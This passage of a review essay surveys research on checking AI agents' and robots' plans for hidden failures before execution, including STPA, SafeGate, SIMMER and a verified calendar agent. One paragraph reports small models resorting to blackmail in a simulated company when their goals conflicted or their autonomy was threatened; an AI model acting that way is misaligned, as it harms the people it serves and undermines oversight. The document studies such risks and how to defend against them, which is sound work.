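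The main test asked models for help that would breach professional ethics in finance, law or medicine. Three language models scored each response from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table averages the scores given to the three small models that Kim and colleagues both prompted and trained: Gemma-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3-8B.

| How the model learned to respond | Without the harm list | With the harm list |
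|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3.22, or 2.62 with a general safety instruction | 2.19 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 2.18 | 1.84 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 1.89 | 1.57 |

Prompting alone cut the harmfulness score by about a third, more than a general instruction to be safe did. Training lowered the score further, but ordinary safety training accounted for much of that improvement. After the full training, the harm list lowered the score by about 0.3 points.

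Even that comparison favours InvThink a little. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the harm lists that the small models learned from, so the small models may have benefited from its knowledge as well as from the method. Gemini was also one of the three judges. The reinforcement learning rewarded only the safety of the final response, so a model could earn the full reward with a poor list of harms.

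In one test, Kim and colleagues had the models act as agents in a simulated company, where their goals conflicted with their employer's or someone threatened to limit their autonomy. The researchers counted harmful actions such as blackmail. Without special instructions, the three small models acted harmfully in 4% to 7% of trials. The InvThink prompt reduced this to 2% or 3%, and the full training reduced it to none in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

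Most of the test requests were ones a model should refuse, which it can do without predicting how anything would go wrong. Avoiding blackmail is therefore a different task from finding a fault in a well-meant plan. The results show that thinking about harm first makes small models behave better, but they provide little evidence about whether it would help with the database move.

### Checking a plan against past mistakes

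*PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan against a short list of mistakes from earlier work. The paper points out that agents usually reflect only after something has failed, which is too late if the agent has deleted an important file.

They drew up the list as follows:

1. An agent attempts each of a set of practice questions three times.
2. A language model takes the questions with both successful and failed attempts, and works out which planning mistakes separate them.
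3. The model merges similar mistakes into categories, with an example of success and failure for each.
4. The researchers remove categories that are too narrow.

Three kinds of mistake remained: not checking an answer against every condition in the task, choosing a tool that won't work, and checking a source too superficially. When the agent writes a new plan, it looks for these mistakes and revises the plan before carrying it out. If it gets stuck later, it writes another plan and reviews that one too.

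The main test was GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. With GPT-4.1, a basic agent solved 46.06% of the 165 tasks and PreFlect solved 58.18%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score rose from 50.30% to 59.39%. Two methods that had the GPT-4.1 agent reflect on its work afterwards each reached 49.70%.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

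| Version, with GPT-4.1 | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 76 | 46.06% |
| PreFlect without the list of past mistakes | 83 | 50.30% |
| PreFlect without re-planning during the task | 85 | 51.52% |
| Full PreFlect | 96 | 58.18% |

The list clearly matters, since the agent solved 13 fewer tasks when it had to criticise its plans without one. On the hardest tasks, its score fell from 38.46% (10 tasks) with the list to 23.08% (6 tasks) without it. Some of that difference may be chance, because the counts are small and the agent attempted each task only once.

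Re-planning contributes about as much as the review before execution. The full method solved 20 more tasks than the basic agent, while the review alone solved nine more. Wang and colleagues give an example in which an agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 unsuccessful steps, it planned to retrieve an archived image of the page. The review showed that its web tool couldn't retrieve images, so the agent read the text of the archived page instead and found the answer.

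An agent moving the database would get no such signal. Only PreFlect's review before execution could help. The list used there might well help find flaw (b), because a row count doesn't check the copy against every condition it has to meet, but the list doesn't cover storage accounts or consent. A company could make its own list from failed database moves, but it would first have to discover those failures.

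The review added only about 18% to the cost of the GAIA run and found fault with 74% of the plans it examined. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of these criticisms were justified. GAIA scores can't show this, because the benchmark grades only the final answer, and an agent could get that right while doing hidden damage along the way.

### A kitchen that keeps track of contamination

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) is a test built specifically for latent failures. It uses a symbolic kitchen, a computer model built from recipes on wikiHow and Instructables, with 77 actions and 262 objects. Each action has preconditions and effects. To grab an egg, for example, a robot must have empty hands, and afterwards it is holding the egg. A language model receives a description of the kitchen and a dish to make, then writes the whole plan before any step is carried out.

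A program then carries out the plan:

1. It reads the next action and checks that the action and its objects exist.
2. It checks the preconditions and records an immediate failure if one doesn't hold.
3. It updates the kitchen, including changes that a cook wouldn't see.
4. After the last action, it inspects the food for contamination, dirt and undercooking, and the appliances for any left on. It records each problem as a latent failure.

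Suppose the robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken and then cuts lettuce on the same board. The robot can carry out every step, so an ordinary simulator would report success. This program marks the board as contaminated when the chicken touches it, and marks the lettuce when it touches the board. If the robot serves the lettuce raw, the plan has a latent failure that nobody can undo.

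Lu and colleagues tested six models on 100 dishes. Even the best, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote only 17 plans with no failures. Many of the failures were immediate ones that a robot would detect at once, such as trying to pick something up with its hands full. But each model also wrote between 29 and 56 plans with a latent failure, usually because it had failed to track contamination.

The researchers then tried two ways of reducing these failures. In the checklist review, the model drafted a plan, then corrected it using a list of things to check. In step-by-step prediction, the model had to predict what each action would change before adding it to the plan, and revise the action if the prediction revealed a problem. The table shows how many of the 100 plans had latent failures.

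| Model | No review | Checklist review | Step-by-step prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 14 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 16 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 46 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 42 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46 | 39 | 37 |

The checklist made a large difference to GPT-5.4 and almost none to Gemini 3 Flash. It increased the number of Gemini's plans with an irreversible failure from 20 to 24, and it also increased the number for DeepSeek and Qwen. A review can therefore introduce new mistakes while it removes old ones, so a company would have to test it on the model it uses.

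Lu and colleagues prefer step-by-step prediction, which they say substantially outperforms the checklist on the strongest models. It led to more plans without any failure, 54 instead of 35 for GPT-5.4 and 52 instead of 44 for Claude. Most of that advantage comes from fewer immediate failures, but for both models, slightly fewer plans had latent failures after the checklist review than after step-by-step prediction.

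The comparison also has a confound, because Lu and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high and switched on extended thinking for Claude in the prediction runs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra reasoning, but not all of it, because DeepSeek improved with its settings unchanged. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because GPT-5.4's average number of latent failures per plan fell by 0.77 in the paper's main results but by 0.58 in its significance test.

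### How much the prompts gave away

A more basic problem is that both sets of instructions come close to describing how the program marks the plans:

| What the program inspects at the end | Checklist | Instructions for step-by-step prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated food | Safe handling of raw meat, and washing hands before touching other food | The same, plus reusing a cutting board |
| Unwashed food | Washing fruit and vegetables | Handling unwashed fruit |
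| Undercooked food | Not mentioned specifically | Serving uncooked eggs |
| Appliances left on | Turning off the stove, oven, grill and water | Keeping track of which appliances are on |

GPT-5.4's improvement from 56 plans to 14 therefore shows that it can apply a list of known dangers to its own plan. This is useful, but foreseeing a danger that nobody has mentioned is a different ability. The equivalent for the database plan would be a checklist with the items "Does any other program write to the old database?" and "Will the backup survive the deletion?" A planner with that list would probably find flaws (a) and (c) if it could look up the answers, but whoever wrote the list would have done most of the foreseeing.

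Lu and colleagues tested the two parts of step-by-step prediction separately in a further experiment with GPT-5.4 and got a consistent result. Keeping track of the kitchen's state reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed at about 1.1. Questions about specific dangers halved latent failures to 0.55, and both parts together reduced them to 0.34. So a model that carefully predicts the effects of each action may still overlook the harmful ones unless it is told which effects are harmful. Once it has that information, the predictions seem to help.

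The program has the same limitation as the prompts. Lu and colleagues' example of a latent failure is a cake made without baking powder, where the mixing and baking go smoothly but the cake doesn't rise. None of the final inspections in their published algorithm would catch this. The test can measure only the kinds of latent failure that someone has written a rule for, so the loss of the consent records would need its own rule.

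SIMMER provides good evidence for reviewing a plan before execution instead of relying on the executor to notice problems. Lu and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 act one step at a time and see the updated kitchen after each action. With ReAct, a widely used method of this kind, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The agent received an error message when its hands were full, but not when it contaminated the lettuce. The extra actions it took to recover from errors also gave it more chances to do hidden damage.

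### More thinking without a checklist

If the gains in SIMMER came largely from the lists of dangers, a model without such a list should gain less from reviewing its plans. An October 2026 test is consistent with this. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 50 planning tasks in plain language, such as moving web traffic between servers or assigning patients to hospital beds. A program then used a formal model of each task, which the planner couldn't see, to check whether every action was possible and whether the plan reached its goal.

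The four models planned in six ways. The table gives their average success rate on the 40 tasks that had a solution.

| Method | What the model does | Average success | Tokens used, compared with a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Writes the plan at once | 35% | 1 |
| Plan-and-Solve | Sketches subgoals first | 45% | About 2 times |
| Step-Back | Lists constraints first | 39% | About 2 times |
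| Chain of thought | Reasons in writing first | 48% | About 3 times |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its draft | 34% | About 5 times |
| Tree of Thoughts | Generates several partial plans, scores them and continues the best | 28% | About 22 times |

The two most resource-intensive methods did no better than writing the plan immediately. Some of the less intensive ones appeared to help, especially chain of thought, but none of the differences for individual models remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. With 40 tasks, a method had to change a model's success rate by at least 25 percentage points to pass that test, so real but moderate gains could easily have gone undetected.

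Self-Refine's poor result is weaker evidence against self-review than it seems, because Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues let the model criticise only mechanical errors, such as unknown names and bad formatting. They set this limit because earlier work had found models unreliable at judging whether their plans made sense. A reviewer with those instructions wouldn't find any of the four flaws in the database plan.

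Self-review got a fairer test when the models acted one step at a time. In one version, a second copy of the model acted as a critic, examining each action before the agent took it and rejecting some with a reason. The critic made almost no difference to how often agents tried something impossible, which ended 66% of attempts with the critic and 67% without. It also used up the agents' limited number of moves, and 15% of attempts ran out. The critic had the same information as the agent and could not observe the situation for itself.

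The agents could check the current state, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure, but they checked before only 7% of their actions. In the database plan, a planner that registers no uncertainty about which programs have access or where the backup is won't check, however long it reasons.

The four models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which are old and don't reason at length before answering. The researchers chose them because the methods were designed for such models. Current models may plan far better. The test also covers actions that can't be carried out and goals that aren't reached, which are different failures from those in SIMMER. Its checking program would accept the database plan if its formal model included only the six steps, since each step is possible and together they complete the move.

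### Naming the decisive questions in advance

A planner that can't check everything might name the facts its plan depends on for a person to check. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in forecasting in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They define a crux as a factual question on which a model's forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer might have changed the forecast.

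One part of the study covered 59 college basketball games. For each game, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. A model read scouting reports on both teams and named the questions on which forecasts would disagree.
2. The same model wrote nine separate forecasts of the game, each from one report on each team.
3. It compared every pair of forecasts and extracted the factual questions on which they took different sides.
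4. The researchers drew up to 25 questions from each list, and a program grouped those that asked about the same thing.
5. They counted the groups that contained questions from both lists.

On average, 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds of question. To interpret this number, Reber and colleagues kept the groups as they were and randomly shuffled the labels that showed which list each question came from. With 25 questions in each list, the chance that a group of *c* questions then contains both labels is:

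*p* = 1 − 2 × C(25, *c*) / C(50, *c*)

Here C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* items from *n*. A group of one question can never count as shared, a group of two has a 51% chance, and a group of three has a 77% chance. Averaged over the actual groups, shuffling gave an overlap of 39.2%, about three times the real one. The real overlap was below the shuffled one in 55 of the 59 games.

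The shuffled figure is roughly the overlap to expect if both lists came from the same source, so the result shows that the model's advance list and its actual disagreements were about noticeably different things. It doesn't show that the model predicts worse than chance, because naming questions at random would probably match almost nothing.

For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for instance, the model predicted a disagreement over whether free throws would be decisive. One of the actual disagreements was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The gap exists partly because the advance questions tended to be more general. When Reber and colleagues asked for questions as specific as the actual ones, it shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points.

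The other part of the study covered 15 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website, such as whether an airline would file for bankruptcy. Here the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. The researchers used eleven prompts to obtain the advance list, one of which was a premortem. In it, they told the model to imagine that the consensus forecast was badly wrong, first too high and then too low, and to work backward to the facts that people had misjudged.

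This is the closest the study comes to testing a premortem, but it is a weak test. Reber and colleagues pooled the questions from all eleven prompts, so the result can't show whether the premortem did better or worse than the other ten. The model that named the questions also saw only the text of the forecasting question, while the forecasts drew on web searches, so it was unlikely to anticipate disagreements over news stories it hadn't read. A second set of advance questions changed the gap by about ten points, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though both sets fell short of the shuffled figure.

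The study also treats every crux as equally important. The gap would matter less if the model missed only questions that would barely have changed the forecast. The study concerns forecasts, which end in a probability or a choice of winner, so it is easy to see when two of them disagree. A plan has no such result to compare, and Reber and colleagues leave open how to find its cruxes.

A crux is a point on which a model's attempts at a plan differ, so comparing the attempts won't reveal a mistake they all share. Many dangerous assumptions in plans are shared in this way. If an AI wrote the database plan nine times and assumed each time that only the website used the old database, the billing job would never become a crux.

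The study gives a practical reason to review a finished draft instead of relying only on predictions made in advance. Questions extracted from a single forecast came much closer to the actual disagreements than the model's advance list did. In the basketball games, the single forecast fell 6.4 points below the shuffled figure, while the advance list fell 26.8 points below it. The database planner may likewise reveal more about its assumptions in its plan than in its answer to a general question about what could go wrong.

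### Combining an AI's list with a team's

Gary Klein, who introduced the premortem, discussed delegating it to AI in an April 2025 essay for Psychology Today, *Can AI Do Pre-Mortems for Us?* An AI needs only seconds to list reasons a plan might fail, so it can do this even for plans that would never justify a meeting. It may also raise subjects outside the team's experience. For example, a language model trained on a great deal of text about privacy law could easily suggest "the company can't show who agreed to marketing" to a group of database engineers.

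A team can supply facts about the company that the AI cannot look up. Reading an AI's list of ways a plan could fail may also lower people's confidence in the plan less than imagining the failure themselves would.

These strengths complement each other, so there is a good case for using both. If the team sees a long, fluent list from an AI first, people may spend their time agreeing with it instead of recalling what they know. It seems better for everyone to write down their own reasons the plan might fail silently, as in an ordinary premortem, and only then read the AI's. The team can use the AI's general warnings to prompt more specific ones. "Another program may still write to the old database" is a guess when it comes from a language model, but someone from billing can name the job and say when it runs.

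The AI could then revise the plan using the team's answers, the kind of specific guidance that seemed to help most in SIMMER and PreFlect. A direct test would compare three groups working on the same plans: teams alone, an AI alone, and teams that see an AI's list after writing their own. The plans would need hidden flaws known to the researchers, including some that only a team member could recognise, so that the researchers could judge each group by the flaws it found and not just by the length of its list.

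## Analysing the system once or analysing every plan

A company that uses the same agent for many database moves would get many of the same warnings each time if it analysed every plan. For example, the agent should always keep a backup outside the account it is about to empty. The company can settle points like this once, by analysing the agent and its tools at design time. The analysis of each plan then only has to cover what is particular to that plan.

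### What a company can settle before any plan exists

| Subject | Decided beforehand | Depends on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can copy and delete databases but can't change who has access | Which database it will delete |
| Order | No deletion until someone has restored the backup from another account | Where this backup is and what it contains |
| Confirmation | A person approves every deletion | Who knows what this database is for |
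| Data | Customer records never go to an outside address | Which records this message includes and who receives it |

*PUDA* (2026) describes software for AI-run laboratories that builds this division into its code. An agent combines named commands into a protocol and chooses their settings. People have reviewed the methods that operate the equipment, and the agent can't rewrite these methods during an experiment. The software can check that a protocol has the right structure and that each command exists. An agent can also wait for a person's approval before heating a reactor or using up samples.

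A protocol can pass the structural checks and still be dangerous, for instance if it adds two chemicals in the wrong order. *Safe-SDL* (2026), another work on AI-run laboratories, uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the difference between a model's skill with language and its understanding of the physical world.

### Why a general agent is hard to analyse in advance

Gianpiero Negri, who leads a robotics safety centre at Amazon, argues in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) that three assumptions behind classical safety standards do not hold for AI robots in very large fleets. The assumptions are that designers fully specify a machine's behaviour, that they can list its faults, and that they validate it once. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) had already discussed moving part of the safety assessment into operation for robots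 that learn new tasks from demonstrations.

Conventional hazard analysis goes through a finite list of functions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARGOS* that a household robot that accepts any instruction has no such list. The same applies to a general software agent. An agent with 20 tools has 64 million possible sequences of six tool calls, even ignoring the data involved. A design-time analysis can avoid most of this work by examining only the 20 tools and their 400 ordered pairs. But it may miss hazards that need three or more steps, and if a tool lets the agent write and run its own code, the list of tools no longer limits what the agent can do.

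An analyst can still apply STPA to the organisation around an agent without knowing the agent's plans. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does this for a company that uses an advanced AI model. Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own tool and found hazards including unlogged requests to the model and guiding principles that change between runs.

Analysts can reuse some of this work. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, condensed an STPA into six scenarios for language models that look up documents, including one in which poor output goes unnoticed. They kept the list short because managers and users can find a long list repetitive and overwhelming when deciding what to test first.

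*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for finding ways that people could lose control of an AI system. It covers only a simple control loop in operation, and leaves out systems with several AI agents or no single controller. The database move arguably already falls outside this scope, because the agent and the billing system both act on the old database.

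System-level analysis can show that nobody can stop the agent or that its reports leave out something important, but it can't find the backup in a plan that hasn't been written yet.

### A calendar agent with two rules

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, recommend building agents for narrow tasks, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. Their example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts using three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email.

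Suppose a user schedules a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease but already has a work meeting with Bob at that time. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment, even though nobody has attacked the system and all three tools have worked.

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such problems beforehand. They begin, as STPA usually does, with what each group of people values and could lose:

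| Stakeholder | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Privacy | Private information leaks |
| Other people at the event | Timely communication | They hear about changes late |

They then look for behaviour that could cause these losses and derive two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential details of the event and leave out private information, such as personal reasons for a change, unless the user authorises it. The agent must also promptly tell the other attendees whenever it updates an event.

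A program can't verify words such as "essential" and "promptly", so the researchers translate the requirements into stricter rules:

- **Data-flow rule:** Event details are private to people who aren't attending. Information derived from them is at least as private. Every email must exclude data that is private to its recipient.
- **Ordering rule:** After each update, the next thing the agent does must be to send one email to every attendee.

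Under the data-flow rule, the agent can tell Bob the new time of the meeting but nothing about the appointment, which Bob isn't attending. The clause about derived information matters because the agent could reveal the appointment without copying its title, for example by writing "I have to see a doctor at noon".

A separate program would intercept every tool call and apply one of four tiers of enforcement:

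| Tier | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses an action | Sending private data by email |
| Mustlist | Requires an action | Emailing each attendee after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits an action without asking | Sending each attendee the first email about an update |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

Developers can choose how strict to be, but their choices may be incompatible. Doshi and colleagues suggest one strict policy that would block any email after the agent has listed the events. But the agent has to list the events to find a conflict, and the ordering rule then requires it to send emails, so it couldn't obey both the policy and the rule. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email, which would avoid this problem.

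### What the Alloy check proves

Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in Alloy, a tool for describing a system in logic and searching for ways the system can break its rules. Their model contains the tools, the messages and the steps an agent can take, with labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness. They defined each hazard as a condition that is either true or false, such as "private data has reached an unauthorised tool". Alloy then checked every possible sequence up to a fixed size.

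It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when there were no rules, but found none with the rules and the required confirmations in place. The agent could still create an event, move it and notify the attendees.

The result is a proof about a model of the calendar tools, for sequences within the search limit. It doesn't rule out a violation in a longer sequence or after someone adds a tool. The program that would intercept the tool calls was still only planned, so the result also isn't a test of a working agent.

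The proof also depends on correct labels. Agents often connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which makes descriptions of a tool's behaviour minimal and optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. If the calendar labelled the medical appointment "public", the agent could send its title to everyone without breaking a rule. Whoever applies the labels could use "unsure" to trigger a confirmation, but only if they realised that the correct label was in doubt.

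Similar rules would help with parts of the database plan. A rule requiring a successful restore from another account before any deletion would expose flaw (c), the misplaced backup, in every plan that had it. A rule against deleting anything labelled "only copy" would protect the consent records only if somebody had given them that label.

### Certificates that depend on conditions

Engineers of farm machinery have faced a similar problem, because a farmer can connect machines from different manufacturers and nobody can analyse every combination in advance. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes a solution called conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. Before a machine goes into use, safety experts establish what it can guarantee and under which conditions. The machine's software then checks those conditions during operation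 to determine which guarantees currently apply.

Their example is a baler that can control the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. One hazard is unwanted acceleration. The baler's manufacturer can deal with causes inside the baler through ordinary safety engineering. It doesn't know which tractor a farmer will use, so it turns causes outside the baler into demands on the tractor and any sensors. When the machines connect, each works out its own guarantees and passes them to the baler, which is responsible for the whole operation. The baler can then set a maximum speed that suits those guarantees.

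*Digital Dependability Identities* (2021) explains that a condition can use the result of any check in operation that gives a true-or-false answer. A certificate for the database agent might guarantee that a deletion loses nothing the company needs, provided that four statements are true:

- Someone has restored the backup from another account.
- No program can still write to the old database.
- The contents of the two databases match.
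- Every department that uses the old database has released it.

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that ConSerts cover a series of variants that engineers have foreseen. If the engineers had left out the last statement, the agent could meet all the other conditions and still delete the consent records.

A certificate specifies what a machine can do safely, but the danger also depends on where the machine is and what is happening around it. Dynamic risk assessment estimates that danger while the machine is operating. One system, SINADRA, uses a network of linked probabilities to combine factors such as the weather, the road layout and how other road users are likely to behave. With such an estimate, a vehicle may be able to keep driving on an empty road with a fault that would require it to stop in a crowd. It need not always assume the worst case, but the estimate may itself come from an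 AI model, so Schneider and colleagues would keep simpler protections as a last line of defence.

The estimate also has to lead to a decision. In *ReSonAte* (2021), if the risk from a hazard rises above a set threshold, the safety argument no longer holds and a contingency plan begins, such as stopping a car or surfacing an underwater vehicle. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), which concerns robots working beside people, gives each level of risk a set of permitted actions, which shrinks as the risk rises. An emergency stop is allowed even when the risk is low.

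Stopping isn't always safe for a software agent. If the database agent halts after step 2, customers can't place orders, whereas if it halts after step 5, the website keeps running on the new database and the originals still exist. The company would have to decide beforehand where the agent can stop and how it should undo a half-finished move.

### Checking a robot's instructions before it moves

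Several recent systems apply a structured hazard analysis to individual instructions. One of the most detailed is SafeGate, described by Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. It uses a set of prompts based on robot safety standards instead of FMEA, HAZOP or STPA, and works in six stages:

1. A language model examines a command at three levels: the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. At each level, it looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, which makes 12 combinations. It also lists important facts that it doesn't have.
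2. The system matches each hazard to a template that people have written, which contains the conditions for preventing it.
3. Fixed rules authorise the command, reject it or defer it. A severe hazard that nobody can prevent leads to rejection. A hazard without a template, or a critical missing fact, leads to deferral.
4. For an authorised command, the templates become a contract. It sets out what must always be true, what must be true before certain actions and what must make the robot stop.
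5. Once a planner has written a plan, a program simulates it step by step and checks every condition in the contract.
6. A monitor checks the conditions again as the robot acts. If it detects a violation, it halts the robot, and the planner can't override it.

The "consequential" category is useful for latent failures because it covers actions that succeed but leave a dangerous situation behind. For the database plan, a contract might require a recoverable copy of every record at all times. The simulation would fail at step 6, provided it tracked which storage account held the backup.

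Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with other systems on a benchmark of 230 commands:

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with a single prompt | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a single prompt | 12.0% | 0% |
| Two systems based on constraints, using GPT-4o | 85.5% and 74.7% | 26% and 39% |

The comparison with GPT-4o alone is the most informative because both systems use the same model. The added structure let the robot do many more safe tasks without accepting more unsafe ones.

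However, the benchmark also contained ambiguous commands, such as "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" when the robot doesn't know what is in the bottle. The right response to these was to ask for more information, which SafeGate did for only 28.3% of them, while GPT-4o alone did so for 91.3%. Missing information is also the main difficulty in the database plan, so SafeGate's zero in the table is less reassuring than it looks.

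The benchmark tested only the first three stages, which come before the planner writes anything. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts, the plan check and the monitor on a real robot, but report no figures on how well they worked. The same researchers produced the benchmark and the first templates, so the templates may suit the benchmark's commands unusually well.

A separate simulation tested 30 hazardous scenarios involving dangerous combinations, missing information or later consequences. SafeGate blocked all 30, while one of the constraint-based systems authorised 28. Because every scenario was hazardous, a system that refused everything would have done as well as SafeGate.

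ARGOS starts from an instruction too, but it produces safety requirements instead of a decision. It looks up physical properties of the people, objects and actions involved, then uses a language model to predict how they might interact. For a robot carrying hot soup near a child, it identified that an emergency stop could spill the soup and scald the child, and proposed limiting how sharply the robot brakes while carrying something hot. Chen and colleagues expanded 48 such situations into 365 hazard scenarios.

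Three people rated a sample of 108 scenarios from ARGOS and two simpler methods. They gave ARGOS an average of 7.26 out of 10 for identifying rare hazards, compared with 6.43 for a plain prompt and 5.29 for a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They called some of the step-by-step answers "correct nonsense", including one that repeated the risk of slipping six times. An AI judge's scores were generally about 1.5 points higher than theirs. The ratings measure the quality of the hazards each method listed, so a method could score well and still miss the worst one. ARGOS relied on properties that experts had written down beforehand, and its advantage may come largely from that knowledge.

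### Combining the two kinds of analysis

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can establish that an agent is safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times. In their example, a care robot must visit three rooms. Before the robot observes anything, its plan can be checked against the instructions and the privacy rules. Once it has current information, it may learn that one room is closed for a clinical procedure and drop that visit. Its speed and distance from people can be checked only as it moves.

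If the three checks guarantee their parts of safety with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all three hold is at least:

*P* ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

Three checks at 99% each give at least 97% overall, and three at 90% give at least 70%. For three at 60%, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues have outlined this architecture but not tested it, and they say that estimating such probabilities from an agent's past runs is an open problem.

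These ideas suggest a procedure for the database company:

1. **Inherit the design rules.** Apply the existing rules to each step, and list the assumptions behind them.
2. **Find what is new.** Look for data, recipients, tools, orders or combinations that the design-time analysis didn't cover.
3. **Analyse the new parts.** Use guidewords or STPA's types of unsafe control action. The analyst should judge the plan without the planner's defence of it, as in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), so that a persuasive explanation can't make up for an unsafe plan.
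4. **Set a deadline for each check.** The agent has to confirm an assumption before the step that relies on it. For example, it should confirm that no program can write to the old database before it starts copying.
5. **Repeat the analysis when something changes.** Go back over every step that relied on the old information.
6. **Update the design rules.** If the analysis finds a hazard that could recur in other plans, add a rule for it.

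PreFlect's agents made and reviewed a new plan when they got stuck, but a plan can also become unsafe while every step is succeeding. The company therefore needs other triggers:

| Change | Example | What to analyse again |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | The agent adds a second copying run | The new step and all later ones |
| An assumption | A program writes to the old database during the copying | Every step that needs the database to stay unchanged |
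| A tool or permission | The company merges two storage accounts | The design rules, then any plan that uses the accounts |
| The AI model | The company installs a newer model | Assumptions about how the agent behaves |
| The scale or surroundings | Ten agents start sharing one database | Time limits and possible conflicts between agents |

Gradual changes are easy to overlook because no single event marks them. In one of Negri's scenarios, new lighting in a warehouse reduces a robot's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm. In another, a company runs 50 robots in a system meant for 20, and the response time rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds although no part has failed. Negri proposes an investigation within 24 hours whenever a safety metric worsens by more than 5%. According to the presentation, the new design satisfies all eight safety requirements, but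 Amazon hadn't yet scheduled the pilot as of March 2026.

### Where the combined procedure fails

The procedure saves work by analysing only what is new, so it depends on someone recognising what is new. The company may have analysed "delete a database" when its agent deleted only temporary test databases. Step 6 uses the same command, so a program that compares commands would not flag it as new. The rules should therefore state the circumstances they cover, and any deletion outside those circumstances should count as new.

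Automatic enforcement has a similar weakness. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) notes that a filter blocks only the violations its model can predict. If the model of the company's systems doesn't include the billing job, the filter will allow the agent to start copying, and the monitor may not check for the job's writes either.

Two plans that are each safe alone can also be dangerous together. While one agent prepares to delete the old database and its storage account, another might move the company's backups into that account to save money. Analysing each plan separately would miss this unless the analysis covered other work in progress. A design rule could prevent it by locking the account to other agents once a deletion is pending.

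New information sometimes arrives too late for a new analysis to help. If a customer disputes a bill a month after step 6, the company can improve its next plan but can't recover the charges. Irreversible steps therefore need to be checked before they are carried out.

A required confirmation may be the best protection for the consent records, because it could work even if neither the planner nor the analyst had heard of them. The company could require an agent to get approval from every department that uses a database before deleting it. The privacy department could then object, as long as it was listed as a user of the database and the person who received the request knew where the consent records were.

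## Reviewing thousands of plans: volume, false alarms and the human reader

A company can save work by analysing only what is new in each plan. But if its agents write thousands of plans a year, it will still get more warnings than its staff can read. Language models have made analyses easy to produce, but someone still has to work out which warnings are true and what to do about them.

### From six steps to a thousand pairs

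Applying STPA's four types of unsafe control action to the six steps of the database plan gives 24 questions, if each step is a single command. Applying eight guidewords to the same steps gives 48 deviations. An analyst who also considers pairs of deviations, such as a bad copy together with a weak check, has 1,128 pairs to examine (48 × 47 ÷ 2). A plan with 60 steps would have ten times as many deviations and about a hundred times as many pairs.

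Liang and Sin's workflow wrote about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. At that speed, a model could fill in the 48 rows in under five minutes. Doing this for 10,000 plans of the same size would take 800 hours of computing, which the company could spread over many copies of the model. A person who spent one minute on each row would need 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Liang and Sin expect such workflows to shift engineers' effort toward reviewing and validating drafts.

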